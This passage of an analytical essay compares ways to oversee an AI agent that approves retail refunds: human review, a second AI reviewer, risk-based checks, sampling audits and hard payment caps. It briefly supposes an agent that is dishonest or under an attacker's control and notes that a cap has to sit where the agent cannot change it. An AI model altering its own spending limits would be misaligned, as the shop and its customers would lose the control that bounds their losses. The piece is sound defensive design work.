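| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time in the system | Time to clear the backlog from an hour's absence |
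|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 hours |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 hours |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Never |

The shop's 312 daily approvals, spread over 13 hours, come to 24 an hour. A rise of about 21% in January would raise that to 29 an hour and make the average customer wait six times as long. The reviewer's idle time keeps the queue short, so a manager who fills the idle 20% with other work will make customers wait longer.

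The last column shows why the reviewer's absence causes such long delays. If the reviewer takes an hour for lunch, 24 approvals pile up, and the backlog then shrinks by only six an hour because new ones keep arriving. The real shop would also close, so an approval from Friday evening might wait until Monday morning, which matters much more than ten minutes at the desk.

Whether customers would notice the ten minutes depends on how long refunds already take. Deloitte (2024) lists a median of 14 days after the retailer receives the return. It also lists a faster alternative, conditional credit when the courier collects the parcel. Head Topics' *Black Friday Return Rates Surge to 20 Percent* reports an average wait of 11 days, but the figure comes from Reveni, a logistics company with an interest in faster refunds. About half of the retailers in the federation's survey take 6 to 10 days to get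 a returned item back on sale, and 40% have had to put outgoing orders ahead of returns because the warehouse lacked capacity. For most shops, the delay comes from the post and the warehouse, so a second party adds almost no time if it checks the policy and the order while the parcel is travelling. Only the warehouse's scan has to be checked later.

A shop that pays refunds on the spot is different. In the same survey, 76% of shoppers preferred a return option with an instant refund or exchange. Offering that at midnight requires an automated check rather than a human reviewer.

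Slow refunds can also cost the shop money directly, because a review meant to prevent wrong payments can take so long that the customer is paid twice. The Paypers describes customers who file a chargeback while the refund is still being processed. If both go through, the shop pays back $180 for a $90 coat.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

Software companies have already added AI workers without adding as many reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

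The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Careful review therefore seems to have grown roughly in line with the number of reviewers and hardly at all in response to the workload.

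Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues warn that this measure of quality misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The result may also be less reassuring for a shop, because undoing a code change is usually easier than getting back $90 from a thief.

The volume figures don't apply well to refunds. Developers produced more code because AI made it faster to write, but a faster approver doesn't make customers return more coats unless an easier process encourages them to. He and colleagues also regard their company as a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and treat its productivity gains as an upper bound. Their findings on how reviewers behaved under a heavier load apply better, since a shop whose sales double will face the same choice between hiring reviewers and accepting less thorough reviews. Developers surveyed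 in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described similar pressure, and the paper warns of "fatigue and shallow or skipped review".

Merchants appear to be moving away from manual checks too. They screened 21% of online orders by hand in the Merchant Risk Council's latest survey, down from 25% in 2024, while the share who named cutting operating costs as their top priority in managing fraud rose from 10% to 29%. The council surveyed more merchants in Europe and Latin America this time, so part of the change may reflect who answered. A drop in abuse doesn't explain the move away from manual checks, since 61% of merchants saw refund and policy abuse increase over the past year.

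### Reviewing only the risky refunds

A shop can save most of a reviewer's time by sending them only the approvals that look risky. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives from payment services companies say payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when an employee steps in. For refunds, that might mean a $600 item, a customer's first order, or a parcel that weighs half as much as the coat it should contain.

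Happy Returns gives each return a risk score. According to CBS News' *Retailers fight return fraud with artificial intelligence*, the company flags about 1% of the returns at its drop-off points, and closer inspection confirms fraud in about 13.5% of those. At that rate, a $2 inspection pays for itself on any refund above about $15. Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* reports that when software at the company's warehouse flags an item as a possible mismatch with the order, a worker decides whether it is fraud.

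At those rates, the company would flag 100 of every 10,000 returns and confirm fraud in 13 or 14. If a shop held every flagged refund, the other 86 or so customers would wait even though nobody had confirmed any fraud by them. The company also says that as many as one return in nine is fraudulent, which is about 80 times the share that these inspections confirm. Its staff may catch some fraud before the scoring stage, or the estimate may be too high, but the scoring may also miss most of the fraud.

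Warning signs are hard to choose. Happy Returns treats a return as suspicious if the customer starts it almost as soon as the parcel arrives. ReBound found that suspicious returns started later than others, at a median of 18 days compared with 9.5. Both may be right, since a customer sending back a cheap copy has no reason to wait, while one who wants to wear a coat before returning it does. A rule that flagged only late returns would miss the copies. Happy Returns also raises the risk score if the customer's postal address has been linked to fraud, which could be unfair to a new tenant.

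The next table compares several designs for the illustrative shop. It assumes that a wrong refund costs $80 and a wrongful refusal $20. A human reviewer costs $2 per case, catches 90% of invalid refunds and refuses 2% of valid ones. The second AI agent errs in half of the cases where the first has erred. In the design based on risk, the shop selects 400 approvals, including 30 of the 50 invalid ones.

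| Design | Cost of checking | Wrong refunds left | Wrongful refusals added | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with caps | $0 | 50 | 0 | $4,000 |
| A person reviews every approval | $18,720 | 5 | 186 | $22,800 |
| A second AI agent can refuse | $187 | 25 | 95 | $4,100 |
| A second AI agent refers its objections to a person | $427 | 28 | 2 | $2,700 |
| A person reviews the 400 riskiest approvals | $800 | 23 | 7 | $2,800 |
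| Pay at once and audit 300 refunds | $600 | 50 | 0 | $4,600 |

Having a person review every refund is by far the worst choice for refunds of this size. A second AI agent that can refuse refunds on its own does no better than no second party, because its wrongful refusals lose about as much as it saves. If the agent can only refer cases to a person, nearly all of those losses disappear, and the person reviews about four cases a day. These cases would be harder than average, so the person would probably make more mistakes than the table assumes.

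The ranking is sensitive to the inputs. Reviewing the 400 risky approvals saves the shop money only if they contain at least 14 of the invalid ones. If a wrongful refusal cost only $5, because most customers complained and got their money the same day, the second agent that can refuse would cost about $2,700 in total and do as well as the two designs that involve a person.

### Paying at once and checking a sample

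In the table, auditing a sample after payment looks like poor value because it prevents none of the month's ordinary mistakes. It isn't a good way to measure them either, because with an error rate of 0.53%, a random sample of 300 refunds has about a one in five chance of containing no invalid refunds.

The audit is valuable because it can catch a rise in invalid approvals early. Suppose the approver starts misreading the policy, and 5% of its approvals become invalid. These would cost the shop about $1,250 a day instead of $133. An auditor who checks ten refunds a day has a 40% chance of seeing an invalid one on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. If the audit ends the problem three weeks sooner than the monthly accounts would have, it saves more than $23,000, enough to pay for over three years of sampling.

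Unlike prior approval, sampling also lets honest customers get their money immediately, and the auditor can take as long as the case needs. The drawback is that the money has gone by the time the auditor finds a bad refund. The shop may recover it from a regular customer who wants to keep the account, but probably not from someone who used a stolen login once. Sampling therefore suits card refunds to established customers much better than payments to new bank accounts.

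### One agent with hard caps

A cap doesn't separate any duties, but for small, frequent refunds it may still be the better control.

If a shop's average refund is $15 instead of $80, the same 50 mistakes a month cost $750, so a second party can save at most that much. Having a person review the 400 riskiest approvals would cost $800, however many mistakes the person caught. Using both a second AI agent and a person would cost about $880, including the mistakes they missed. A single agent pays refunds in seconds, needs no handover and can't be held up because a second party is offline.

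Caps also depend on fewer assumptions. A second agent helps only if it has its own evidence, doesn't share the approver's mistakes and is willing to refuse. A payment service that stops at $40,000 a day only has to add up the day's refunds and compare the total with the limit, whether the agent is honest, confused or under an attacker's control. The cap has to be in the payment service, where the agent can't change it, but a second party's approvals need the same protection.

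Even with $80 refunds, the case for caps is respectable. The best two-party design in the table saves about $1,300 a month compared with the single agent. If building and maintaining the second party takes $3,000 of engineering time a month, it has to save another $1,700 a month by preventing rare, large losses. To do that, it would have to prevent a $40,000 loss, the most that the cap allows in a day, about once every two years. A shop that has never had such a loss could reasonably doubt that it would.

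The cap does not prevent theft that keeps total refunds below the limit. The shop normally pays out about $25,000 a day, so an attacker could take $15,000 a day without exceeding the $40,000 cap. Over a month that is $450,000. Daily reconciliation would limit the loss to a day or two of theft, so it is essential to this design, whereas a shop with two parties can treat it as a backup. A tight cap can also delay honest refunds. If returns double in January, honest refunds alone will come to about $50,000 a day, and about 125 customers will have to wait each day unless someone other than the agent raises the limit in advance.

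Caps also work poorly for large or unusual payments. A cap high enough to allow a $2,000 refund on a sofa also allows a mistaken refund of $2,000. The shop could therefore let one agent pay ordinary card refunds within caps and require a second party for refunds on expensive items or to new bank accounts.

### Limits that add up refunds

Any review threshold that applies to each refund separately gives people a reason to keep their claims below it. If a person reviews only refunds above $416, a customer who makes 20 false claims of $400 receives $8,000 without a review.

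The gap arises because the formula behind the threshold treats each refund as a separate decision with the same 0.53% chance of being wrong. But if a customer's first claim was false, the next one is much more likely to be false too, so the amount at stake is the total that customer could take. The shop should therefore also apply the threshold to a running total, for example by sending a case to a person once a customer's refunds within 90 days exceed $416.

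A refund limit that resets at midnight lets someone take a full day's allowance at 11:55 p.m. and another ten minutes later, so a rolling 24-hour limit is safer than one based on the calendar day. A dishonest customer can also open several accounts, so it helps to total refunds by card and delivery address as well as by account. A cap on everything the agent pays limits the loss if those checks miss something.

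A customer who reaches the limit should get a review rather than an automatic refusal, because some honest people return a lot. Shoppers aged 18 to 30 in the federation's survey returned an average of 7.7 online purchases in a year and spent about $208 per order. If they returned whole orders, that would be roughly $400 every three months across all shops, and a loyal customer of one shop could reach the limit without doing anything wrong. In Blue Yonder's *Nearly Half of Americans Who Shop With AI Have Returned a Recommended Item* (2026), a survey by a supply-chain software company, 82% of Americans said they would shop less or stop shopping at a retailer that limited their returns because they returned too often, but only 29% said they had stopped using a retailer in the past year because of a stricter policy. Even if the smaller figure is closer to the truth, a shop that blocks frequent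 returners could easily lose more in sales than it saves by preventing false refunds.
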